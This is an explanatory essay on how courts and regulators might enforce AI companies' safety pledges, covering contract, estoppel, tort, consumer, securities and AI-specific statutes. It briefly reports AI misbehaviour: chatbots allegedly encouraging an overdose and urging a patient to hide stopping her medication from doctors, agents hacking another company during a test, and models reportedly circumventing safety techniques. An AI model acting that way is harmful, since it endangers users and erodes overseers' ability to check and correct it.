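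A competitor that slowed down because its rival had promised to do the same could show much clearer reliance. But section 90 lets courts limit the remedy as justice requires, and some award only what the plaintiff lost by relying on the promise. In the two-company race described earlier, the only company that kept its promise earned $2 billion, but it would have earned $5 billion if it had ignored the rival's promise and raced too. Its reliance loss is therefore $3 billion, compared with $8 billion in expectation damages. The rival gained $5 billion by breaking its promise, so it would be $2 billion ahead even if it were certain to pay for the reliance loss. Estoppel can thus give the competitor a valid claim, but the damages may be too small to make the promise worth keeping.

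English law is even less favourable to claimants. Since *Combe v Combe* (1951), English courts have generally treated promissory estoppel as a defence. It can stop someone from going back on a promise not to insist on an existing right, but it doesn't create a new right to sue.

### Musk's attempt to enforce OpenAI's founding promise

Elon Musk's case against OpenAI is the most prominent attempt so far to hold an AI company to an early promise, though that promise concerned the company's structure rather than a safety test. Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million, alleged that its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, had broken a promise to keep it a nonprofit.

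Musk's first complaint, filed in a California state court in February 2024, included claims for breach of contract and promissory estoppel. It described a "founding agreement" that his lawyers had pieced together largely from emails and OpenAI's incorporation papers. He withdrew it that June and sued in federal court in August. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* reported that the claims the federal judge eventually dismissed were for breach of charitable trust (the misuse of money given for a charitable purpose) and unjust enrichment (the unfair retention of a benefit).

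Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, undo OpenAI's restructuring and order a payment. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* put the payment at $150 billion. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) put it at more than $130 billion and reported that it would have gone to OpenAI's nonprofit arm.

After a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-person advisory jury found unanimously on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding the same day. According to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, the deadlines were three years for the charitable trust claim and two for unjust enrichment. Musk testified that he understood the full extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023, but the jury found that he had known of the conduct as early as 2021. Musk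 said he would appeal.

The verdict therefore left open whether OpenAI had made an enforceable promise. Gold and Delouya report that OpenAI's lawyers denied it had, arguing that Musk's donations came with no commitment to remain a nonprofit and that he had himself pushed for a for-profit entity. Each side had to use old emails, text messages and meeting notes to reconstruct what the parties had understood a decade earlier. The evidence even included Brockman's personal diaries, which shows how much internal material a determined plaintiff can obtain.

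Unlike most people who might sue over a safety pledge, Musk had dealt directly with the founders, had given them money and could afford a long trial. Time limits could be an even greater obstacle for others. The limit for a contract claim usually starts running when the company breaks the promise, even if nobody has been hurt yet, and California allows four years to sue over a written contract. Suppose a company openly drops a written security promise in 2026, and thieves use its stolen model to hurt people in 2031. The contract claim could expire in 2030, before anyone is hurt. The limit for a personal injury claim normally starts running at the injury, which is one reason to look to tort law.

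### Outsiders to someone else's contract

A person can sometimes enforce a contract that two other parties made for that person's benefit. California's Supreme Court set out its test in *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019). The outsider must stand to benefit from the contract, and the parties must have been motivated in part by a wish to provide that benefit. Letting the outsider sue must also fit the contract's aims and what the parties reasonably expected.

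A safety pledge usually fails before a court applies that test, because there is no underlying contract. If two developers signed a binding agreement to test every model, or the government bought a model on terms that required testing, protecting the public would plausibly be one purpose of the contract. It is much less plausible that a developer would have agreed to let every member of the public sue.

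American courts have long worried about creating duties to an indefinite number of people. In *H.R. Moch Co. v. Rensselaer Water Co.* (1928), a water company had contracted with a city to supply its fire hydrants. It allegedly let the pressure fall during a fire, and a warehouse burned down. New York's highest court refused to let the warehouse's owner recover damages, partly because of this worry. AI companies' safety pledges are meant to protect even more people, so the scale of a possible disaster gives judges a reason to reject the duty altogether.

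England's Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets the parties avoid this uncertainty by stating that a named group may enforce the contract. They can just as easily exclude outsiders, and commercial contracts often do.

Some safety groups have sued without claiming to be anyone's beneficiary. In September 2026, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sued OpenAI over a July incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test. ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reported that the group said its injury was the staff time and money it had diverted to explaining the incident to regulators and the public. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

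Four other nonprofits relied on the same kind of injury when they sued five developers in November under California's unfair competition law, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. They asked the court to stop the companies from developing or releasing new models. As reported, neither suit seeks damages for a broken promise.

### Taking on a protective task

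A company that starts a protective task may have to perform it carefully even if nobody paid for it. Section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* covers a person who undertakes services for someone else and should recognise that third parties' safety depends on them. If that person is careless and a third party suffers physical harm, the victim can recover in any of three situations:

- the carelessness increased the risk of harm;
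- the defendant had taken over a duty that the other person owed to the victim;
- the harm came about because someone relied on the undertaking.

A safety pledge fits this rule badly. A developer that tests its own model is arguably doing its own job and not providing a service to anyone else. Many courts also measure an increase in risk against what would have happened if the defendant had never offered to help. On that approach, a company that promises a test and never runs it leaves the public no worse off than if it had stayed silent. The victim must then prove reliance, which is difficult for the reasons already described. The rule also covers only physical harm, so a hospital whose only loss was the $2 million it spent on replacement tests would recover nothing under it.

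One current case uses the doctrine against an individual. Michael Lines survived an overdose in March 2025 and blames ChatGPT for encouraging it. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), his lawyers allege that Altman personally took over pre-release safety work on OpenAI's model GPT-4o so that the company could launch one day before a competitor, and that he ordered staff to finish in days work that normally took months. They argue that this increased the risk to users and that Altman had taken on OpenAI's duty to those users. Because Altman and OpenAI are separate defendants, the lawyers can say that he undertook a task for someone else. But the claim rests on what he allegedly did inside the company, and it would be the same if OpenAI had never made a public pledge. No court has yet tested the allegations.

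Section 324A may fit outside auditors better than developers. In *Nelson v. Union Wire Rope Corp.* (1964), an insurer had voluntarily inspected a building site for safety. A hoist fell, and the Supreme Court of Illinois held that the injured workers could recover from the insurer. An AI auditor also provides another company with a service that outsiders' safety depends on. If it carelessly approved a model and the developer dropped its own checks as a result, people physically injured by the model could argue that the section covers them. Careful auditors would probably charge for that risk, and some might decline the work.

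### Pledges as evidence of reasonable care

In an ordinary negligence suit, the company already has a duty to take reasonable care, and the pledge helps to show what reasonable care required, so the plaintiff doesn't need to show that the pledge was binding. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* describes how this could work across an industry. Companies promise a precaution and begin to follow it, and experts come to regard it as sound. Once the precaution is common, even if not universal, a plaintiff can use it as evidence against a company that skipped it.

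A company's violation of its own safety rules can also count against it. Many American courts admit such rules as evidence but do not treat a violation as negligence in itself, since a company may choose to be more careful than the law demands. Some courts exclude the rules, partly because companies would write weaker ones if they expected them to be used in court. AI companies could likewise respond to litigation by replacing "we will" with "we aim to".

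A broken pledge is also weaker evidence than a broken statute. The Lines complaint invokes a California rule under which breaking a safety statute creates a presumption of negligence. The plaintiff must prove that the breach caused the injury, that the statute was meant to prevent that kind of injury, and that the victim belongs to the group it protects. The defendant must then show that it took care. Breaking a company's own pledge doesn't create this presumption, so the plaintiff must still prove negligence.

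Industry practice can also set a low standard. Weil (2024) points out in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that negligence law would only require developers to implement well-established safety practices. An ambitious pledge by a single company is therefore poor evidence of what others should have done. Going by the 2025 scorecard, a plaintiff could easily prove that publishing capability reports is customary, but would struggle to prove that protecting model weights is.

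Courts can reject a lax industry custom as the standard of care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided if they had carried working radios and heard the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios then, but the appeals court still found the tugs unseaworthy, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. A pledge is especially useful to a plaintiff making this argument. If every leading developer has publicly called a safeguard necessary and none has installed it, they can hardly claim they didn't know it was needed.

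For the same reason, a company cannot completely escape an old pledge by deleting it. Anthropic's 2025 policy can no longer oblige it to pause, if it ever did, but the old text could still help a plaintiff show that the company had foreseen a danger and thought a precaution practical. Anthropic could answer that it later changed its mind for good reasons, such as the speed of its rivals, and a jury would have to weigh them.

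### What plaintiffs have argued so far

Plaintiffs are already using AI companies' published safety standards in court, mostly in cases about harm to individual users. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts eight state complaints and five private ones against OpenAI in one week of October 2026. In the private injury cases, lawyers have favoured tort and consumer law. Jane Doe's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), for example, lists claims in negligence, product liability and unfair competition, but none in contract or estoppel.

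Several of these cases draw on the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for how its models should behave. In Tech Justice Law's *FINAL J. Irwin AMENDED OpenAI Complaint* (2025), lawyers for Jacob Irwin, a Wisconsin man, wrote that OpenAI had designed these specifications to prevent the harms at issue. The parents of Sam Nelson, who died of an overdose at 19, allege that ChatGPT gave him detailed drug advice contrary to the safety metrics OpenAI uses to assess its models, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*.

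The parents of Bowen Wan make the most developed argument of this kind. Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after stopping her seizure medication. Her parents allege that ChatGPT designed a 25-day plan to reduce the dose to zero and urged her to keep it from her doctors. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, they cite the Model Spec, under which users could not override the ban on reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance against regulated medical advice had lower authority. The parents say this proves that OpenAI knew how to build a firm limit, and that it should have built one for medication. OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and said Wan had used a model it has since withdrawn. It had not answered in court when the suit was reported.

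Wan's parents are therefore criticising the rulebook as well as the company's conduct, so their argument would still apply even if OpenAI had followed every rule. Other plaintiffs compare OpenAI with its competitors. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) summarises earlier cases in which families argued that safer designs were feasible, citing, among other things, effective guardrails that other companies had deployed. If judges accept such arguments, one company's working safeguard could become evidence against another that lacks it.

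A lawsuit in Hawaii comes closer to enforcing safety pledges themselves. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, the plaintiff says he wants a court to make OpenAI restore its commitment to spend 20% of its resources on alignment and safety research, and implement the safety framework in its essay "Planning for AGI and Beyond". He argues that this merely asks the company to follow standards it has publicly endorsed. OpenAI's original promise, made in July 2023, was narrower than the commitment he describes, though the 20% figure seems specific enough for a court to apply. It offered 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. As OpenAI's computing power grew, that became a shrinking share of the total.

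Companies' warnings about their own products can help plaintiffs too. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed in the November suit against five developers, quotes their executives at length on the possibility of catastrophe. In a negligence case, such statements would help prove that the harm was foreseeable. A promise of a specific safeguard is evidence that the company also knew what to do about it.

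### Proving that the broken promise caused the harm

A plaintiff who proves carelessness must still show that keeping the promise would probably have prevented the injury. Suppose a model has a 5 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 billion accident if the developer skips a promised audit, and a 3 in 1,000 chance if the developer performs it. If the developer skips the audit and the accident happens, there is a 40% chance that the audit would have prevented it. Under the usual standard of more likely than not, the victims recover nothing, although skipping the audit raised the expected harm by $20 million. If the audit would have cut the risk to 2 in 1,000, that chance becomes 60% and the victims recover everything. A small difference in how well the audit works, which may be unknown, therefore raises the developer's expected liability from zero to $50 million.

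Courts sometimes shift the burden of proof to a defendant whose own failure left the plaintiff without evidence. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned, with no witnesses, in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign that the law required in a lifeguard's absence. The Supreme Court of California made the motel prove that its failure had not caused the deaths, since a lifeguard would also have been a witness. A skipped safety test leaves a similar gap, because the missing results might have shown whether the danger was detectable. But the motel had violated a statute, and a court might be less willing to shift the burden for a broken pledge.

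CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* reports that Nelson's parents cite a California law that bars AI companies from defending themselves by saying that a chatbot caused the harm autonomously. The parents must still prove that the product harmed their son.

For promises to slow down or pause, causation may be impossible to prove. In Weil's example, Meta could plausibly be liable if it releases an open model and a terrorist group modifies it to build a biological weapon. Suppose instead that Chinese developers learn from the model and catch up, OpenAI hurries in response, and OpenAI's next system causes a disaster. Weil considers it implausible that a court would hold Meta liable, because the connection is too remote. Breaking a promise to pause does much of its damage in this second way, by pushing rivals to take risks, and the victims can sue only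 the rival whose system eventually hurts them.

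## How regulators and statutes punish broken pledges

Government agencies can often act on a broken promise before anyone is hurt, so they avoid the problems of proving causation that defeat many private claims. In the United States, their main tool is the law against deceiving consumers. That law treats a pledge as a statement that may be true or false, so it doesn't matter that the company received nothing in exchange. Several newer statutes go further and require AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

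### When a broken promise becomes a deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, explained in a 1983 policy statement what makes a practice deceptive:

- a company makes a representation, omits something or does something that is likely to mislead consumers;
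- those consumers are acting reasonably in the circumstances;
- the matter is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do.

The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone or that any consumer lost money.

Suppose a developer's website says an outside auditor tests every new version of its chatbot, and the developer skips an audit but leaves the claim up. The claim is now false, and a reasonable customer would believe it. It is probably also material, because the FTC presumes that express claims matter to consumers and generally presumes the same of safety claims.

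A promise about the future is harder to call false when a company makes it. The FTC can argue that the company never intended to keep the promise or, more easily, that the company kept advertising the promise after breaking it. Neither argument works well against a company that openly withdraws a pledge before acting against it, as Anthropic did with its general pledge to pause.

Withdrawing a pledge is riskier when it affects people who dealt with the company on the old terms. In 2004 the FTC accused Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, of renting out customers' personal information after promising not to, and of applying a revised privacy policy to information it had already collected. A customer who bought a year's access to a model because of a promised audit might have a similar complaint. But a pledge to pause protects members of the public, who bought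 nothing on the old terms. Deception law therefore mostly deters companies from breaking their pledges without saying so.

### Applying the test to the joint pledges

In *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just "Voluntary"* (2023), the law firm Kelley Drye argued that the FTC could enforce the White House commitments this way. Senior officials from each company had publicly affirmed them, and some companies had repeated them on their own websites. Many of the commitments were vague, but the promises to test models and report their limitations were specific enough for the FTC to act on. The agency judges a statement by the net impression it leaves on an ordinary consumer, so words such as "developing" and "prioritizing" would protect the companies less than in a contract case.

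Kelley Drye also noted that the FTC had brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply with voluntary programmes such as Privacy Shield, which governed transfers of personal data from the European Union to the United States. Those cases were easier than most AI cases would be, because the FTC could often check a company's claim against a list of participants. No comparable list shows whether a company kept its risks acceptable. The firm concedes that most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, so courts have had few chances to test the agency's approach.

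The materiality requirement also makes it harder to use consumer protection law to enforce promises that mainly protect people other than a company's customers. A parent choosing a chatbot cares whether it is safe for a child, but might not choose a different one after learning that the developer guarded its model weights poorly, even though theft of the weights could do far more damage. The FTC's presumption of materiality helps, but a company could try to rebut it with evidence about what its customers consider when they buy.

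The FTC could make a similar argument about the 2026 Accord. The Accord's central sentence only states an opinion, but a signing ceremony with the president may have given the public the impression that six companies had agreed to outside audits. The companies could reply that Trump himself called the Accord "morally binding" and that news coverage widely described it as unenforceable. The December follow-up gives the FTC a stronger basis for a claim, because a company that said it had hired an external auditor by the deadline when it had not would be making a false statement of fact. But a company that missed the deadline and admitted it probably would not be deceiving anyone.

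Enforcement also depends on the FTC's priorities. On 1 July 2026 the agency proposed a policy statement on AI and deception, summarised on the law firm Covington's blog Inside Privacy (2026). The FTC holds that AI companies have promised, partly by implication, that their systems aim to give accurate, objective and useful answers. A company that secretly steers the answers towards other goals may therefore deceive its users, even if it does so to comply with a state law, though it can avoid this by clearly disclosing what it does.

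The FTC is thus willing to infer promises that AI companies never wrote down, which should make written promises easier to enforce. But the proposal targets hidden changes to a model's answers, including those made under public pressure, and not neglected safety work. A developer that quietly trained its model to withhold dangerous information could conceivably face questions under this approach.

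Reuters reported on 30 September 2026 that an FTC official had confirmed an industry-wide investigation of AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. An investigation lets the FTC demand internal records before it decides whether to sue, which could make it much easier to prove a breach that outsiders cannot see.

### An order not to do it again

When the FTC wins or settles a deception case, it usually obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, that forbids the company to repeat the deception. The company owes a civil penalty only if it later violates the order. The maximum penalty, as adjusted in January 2025, was $53,088 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation can count separately. Facebook's 2012 privacy settlement included no fine, but in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion to settle claims that it had violated the 2012 order.

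The first breach may therefore bring a company little more than legal fees and embarrassment. An order could still deter a developer that has skipped one audit from skipping the next. But an order is much less useful when the company needs to break its promise only once, as with a promise not to release a particular dangerous model.

The FTC once had a quicker way to recover money for a first offence. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets it ask a federal court for an injunction, and for decades courts also used it to order businesses to pay refunds and give up profits. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that section 13(b) does not authorise such payments. The FTC had won $1.27 billion from a payday-lending business in that case in the lower courts.

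The FTC can still use another route, under section 19, but it is slower. The agency must first win an administrative order, then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The court can then order refunds or damages for consumers, but not punitive damages.

Suppose a million subscribers paid $20 a month and the developer misled them about its audits for six months. Even a full refund would come to $120 million, less than the $150 million that the developer in the earlier example gained by skipping an audit. People who never subscribed would receive nothing, and they could not sue under section 5, which only the FTC can enforce.

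### State lawsuits against OpenAI

States have their own laws against deceptive practices, and many allow penalties for a first offence. At least ten states used such laws against OpenAI in 2026, beginning with Florida on 1 June.

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains ten counts against OpenAI and Altman, including deceptive practices, negligence, defective design and public nuisance. Florida law treats an act as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to the consumer's detriment, a test that closely resembles the FTC's. The state alleges that OpenAI falsely assured the public that ChatGPT was safe and had gone through adequate safety testing.

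The allegation about testing comes closest to a broken pledge. Like Michael Lines's lawyers, the state alleges that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's safety testing to launch ahead of Google. The state says OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required extensive evaluation by experts and outside auditors for high-risk systems. If the state can prove this, it could use the framework to show what OpenAI had led people to expect.

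The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its 20% computing pledge by giving the "superalignment" team, which worked on keeping advanced AI under control, only 1% to 2%, mostly on the company's oldest and worst chips. In the complaint, the state presents this as part of Altman's record as a manager and doesn't list it among the deceptive statements. That may be sensible. The state argues that ChatGPT's safety is material because it affects whether people subscribe, and it would be harder to show that subscribers cared how OpenAI divided its computing power among research teams.

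Florida is asking for damages, the surrender of profits, a permanent injunction and penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. A violation counts as wilful if the company should have known its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The attorney general, James Uthmeier, said the penalties could reach billions of dollars, according to WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*.

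That depends on how a court counts violations. The maximum would be $500,000 if it counted each of 50 misleading advertisements as one violation, and $10 billion if it counted each of a million misled users. According to the complaint, ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida.

A case against Meta suggests that courts may accept high counts of violations. *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that a New Mexico jury found 75,000 violations and imposed a $375 million penalty under a law that caps each violation at $5,000. The same number of violations would allow a penalty of up to $750 million in Florida. New Mexico also won a $567 million order to abate a public nuisance, which means repairing a harm to the community as a whole.

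A state could sue over an AI disaster under public nuisance law without having to show that the company misled a customer. But courts disagree about what the law covers. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, holding that the state's nuisance law did not cover the marketing and sale of lawful products.

OpenAI moved the Florida case to federal court in July, but a federal judge sent it back in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September the state asked for a temporary injunction. Its requests include an order barring OpenAI from developing any new model without independent safeguards and approval (WLRN, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*). OpenAI replied that it had already paused training its most capable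 models and would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards in place.

The motion also uses Altman's statement to the United Nations Security Council five days earlier that companies should not train models unless they could make "an extremely strong case" for keeping them under human control. According to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026), the attorney general argued that if Altman was serious, OpenAI should agree to the order. In late October, Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* mentioned the request but no ruling on it. It also reported that Florida and New Mexico had rejected an $18 billion settlement with Meta over child safety, which gives an idea of how much many states can demand together.

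Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October. According to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026), the states all allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe but designed it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks. They also claim that ChatGPT is a public nuisance.

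The plaintiffs want civil penalties, damages, changes to ChatGPT, and the profits OpenAI made from young users who came to harm, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). They also want a court to bar OpenAI from building self-improving AI unless the company can make sure that such systems follow human values. That demand goes well beyond the usual remedy for misleading advertising, and a judge may find it hard to connect to a claim about how ChatGPT treats teenagers.

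OpenAI's spokesman said that "no system is perfect" and pointed to its age-specific protections, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). Mint also reports that Arizona accuses the company of abandoning its original public-interest mission for commercial gain. Texas makes a similar claim in a suit announced later in October. The Post Newspaper's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026) quotes OpenAI's founding promise to work for humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The eight states' claims were still unproven in early December.

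### Safety statements to investors

Once a developer sells shares to the public, investors can also sue over false statements about safety. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 covers the registration statement, including the prospectus, that a company files before it first sells shares. Buyers can recover from the company for an untrue statement of material fact in that document without proving that the company knew it was false. Rule 10b-5 also covers later statements, such as annual reports and speeches, but investors must prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly and that this caused their loss.

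Companies often reply that their assurances were too vague for any investor to rely on. Hewlett-Packard used this defence after its chief executive resigned over breaches of the company's ethics code. In 2017 the federal appeals court that covers California held that the code was aspirational, so promoting it did not imply that everyone at the company obeyed it. A court would probably treat "safety is core to our mission" the same way.

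More specific statements are riskier. In 2010 an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Investors alleged that the company had misled them about its safety record, including its published injury rates. A federal judge allowed the case to proceed, and it later settled for $265 million. An AI company that falsely told investors an outside auditor had tested every model would face a similar risk. The Massey settlement went to investors, and the miners' families had to bring their own claims.

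Anthropic's prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, instead warns investors at length. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages describe risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company writes that its models increasingly perform its safety research, and that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work. It also says that its models have become better at circumventing some safety techniques, so its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline".

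The listing evidently went ahead, since Anthropic's shares were trading when it announced in November that it would delay training its next model. Its warnings help protect it, because investors can hardly claim they weren't told the technology was dangerous. But a warning that something may happen can mislead if the company knows it already has. In 2021 the appeals court that had ruled for Hewlett-Packard let investors sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, for warning of possible privacy failures without disclosing that it had already discovered one. Investors could make the same argument against an AI company that warned its safety tests might become unreliable when it knew they had already failed.

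Even when a claim succeeds, the damages depend on what investors lost, not on the harm to others. Suppose investors buy 100 million shares at $50 in an AI company's initial public offering. The company falsely says in its prospectus that an auditor tested every model, and the price falls to $45 when the truth comes out. The investors could claim up to $500 million under section 11, unless the company proved that something else caused part of the fall. But if investors thought the audits were a waste of money, the price might not fall, and they would recover nothing. The threat of such a suit therefore makes a company keep its safety promises only to the extent that its investors value them.

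If a disaster made the shares worthless, the investors' claim would be limited to the $5 billion they had paid, however much harm the disaster did to others. Paying that claim would leave the company with less money for the victims. Bankruptcy law partly protects victims by ranking shareholders' fraud claims behind those of ordinary creditors, including injured people, but it does not protect people who are hurt after the company has settled with its investors.

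### Statutes that bind developers to their own frameworks

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes a company's own safety framework legally binding. Its strictest requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards and protects its model weights.

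A developer breaks the law if it departs from its framework or makes a materially false statement about its compliance, though reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. The state does not have to show that the company misled a consumer, or that anyone relied on the framework or was hurt. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation.

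The duty is only as strict as the framework, which the company can change. After a material change, the company has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so the public may learn of the change only after it takes effect. A company can also keep its more ambitious promises in a different document. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet California's SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Departing from the voluntary policy would not in itself break the law, though a false public statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk could.

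Vague wording also makes pledges harder to enforce under a statute. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, and the group said the company's framework therefore required safeguards against the model escaping control. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. A court would have to decide what the framework required before it could decide whether OpenAI had complied.

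New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the California model. As first passed, it allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final version cut these to $1 million and $3 million. Illinois legislators have taken up a similar bill, SB 315.

The Trump administration wants to replace such state laws with a single, lighter national standard. In a July proposal, the FTC suggested that federal law may override state laws that require companies to deceive consumers. That argument applies poorly to SB 53, because the law mainly requires developers to publish their safety plans and follow them, not to change their models' answers.

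The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks (those that could affect the whole EU market) and to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these requirements. Its safety chapter commits signatories to write a safety framework, implement it and keep it up to date. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

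Breaking the code is not itself an offence, but a company that did so would lose its simplest way to show that it was complying with the Act. Meta refused to sign, but it must still follow the Act. The European Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act, or gives it misleading information, and must consider commitments made under the code when it sets the amount. If a developer under investigation offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can also make that offer legally binding.

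The table compares the maximum penalties with the $150 million gain from skipping an audit, assuming that the authorities prove every violation and the court always imposes the maximum.

| Law | What the penalty is for | Maximum penalty | Violations needed to reach $150 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act | Violating an earlier FTC order | $53,088 per violation | 2,826 |
| Florida consumer law | Wilful unfair or deceptive practice | $10,000 per violation | 15,000 |
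| California SB 53 | Departing from the framework or misstating compliance | $1 million per violation | 150 |
| New York RAISE Act | Departing from the framework or misstating compliance | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 51 |
| EU AI Act | Breaking the Act's rules for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 1, if turnover is at least $5 billion |

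Skipping a promised audit and then claiming to have done it might count as two violations in California, for a penalty of at most $2 million, or just over 1% of the gain. Florida's general consumer law has a much lower maximum per violation, but the total penalty could be far larger because a single false claim can reach millions of customers. The Florida law works best for promises about products people buy, and would be of little use if a company broke a promise about a model it used only internally.

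The EU fine is the only one in the table that grows with the company. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million, which would outweigh the $150 million gain if the chance of being fined were more than one in four. But a company that breaks a promise to win a race can gain much more. In the earlier example, the only company to break its promise gained $5 billion. Even if the fine were certain, it could exceed that gain only if the company's turnover were above about $167 billion. California would have to prove 5,000 violations to impose penalties of that size.

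Leading developers could afford most of these fines, so authorities should have little trouble collecting them. But unlike compensation, none of the maximum fines increases with the harm done.

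## What makes a harm too large to compensate

A harm is noncompensable if nobody could in practice pay the damages for it, or if money could not make good what people lost. This can happen for four different reasons:

- the damages exceed what the company owns;
- they exceed what insurers can cover;
- the law gives victims no claim for part of the harm, or puts too low a price on it;
- no claimants or working courts remain.

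A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay all the damages it is liable for. Its collectible assets are what claimants could actually get from it and its insurers, which is usually much less than the assets listed in its accounts.

A single accident that a large company could easily pay for can make a startup judgment-proof. Even a loss of a few thousand dollars can go uncompensated, however rich the company is, if the person who suffered it has no legal right to sue.

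### Anthropic's money and the size of a disaster

Few possible defendants have more cash than Anthropic. Its October 2026 prospectus lists $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments as of 30 June, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*. Among companies other than banks, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway had larger cash reserves (Williams 2026, *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*).

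Anthropic (2026) reported receiving about $91.6 billion from its public offering in November and $26.0 billion from a private sale of shares, before costs. The company has also been spending, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Potential Bond Issues May Be Rated Junk Despite $1.1 Trillion Valuation* cites an estimate of about $96 billion in cash, apparently without the new money. Together these figures suggest that Anthropic had roughly $210 billion in cash at the end of November.

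Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, puts the cost of Hurricane Katrina at $125 billion and cites an estimate that Covid cost the United States $16 trillion. He uses these figures as reference points because an AI system might help someone sabotage infrastructure or spread a virus worse than Covid.

Deaths can be priced with the value of a statistical life, which governments use to decide whether safety measures are worth their cost. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2024 was $13.7 million. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, they would together pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death. At that value, a million deaths come to $13.7 trillion, about 65 times Anthropic's cash. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil also uses the example of a million deaths and expects the damages to bankrupt the company responsible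 and exceed any plausible insurance policy.

| | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Damage from Hurricane Katrina | 125 |
| Anthropic's cash, late November 2026 (rough estimate) | 210 |
| Anthropic's computing and other commitments | about 900 |
| Anthropic's market value, late November 2026 | about 1,180 |
| One million deaths at the official value | 13,700 |
| Estimated cost of Covid to the United States | 16,000 |

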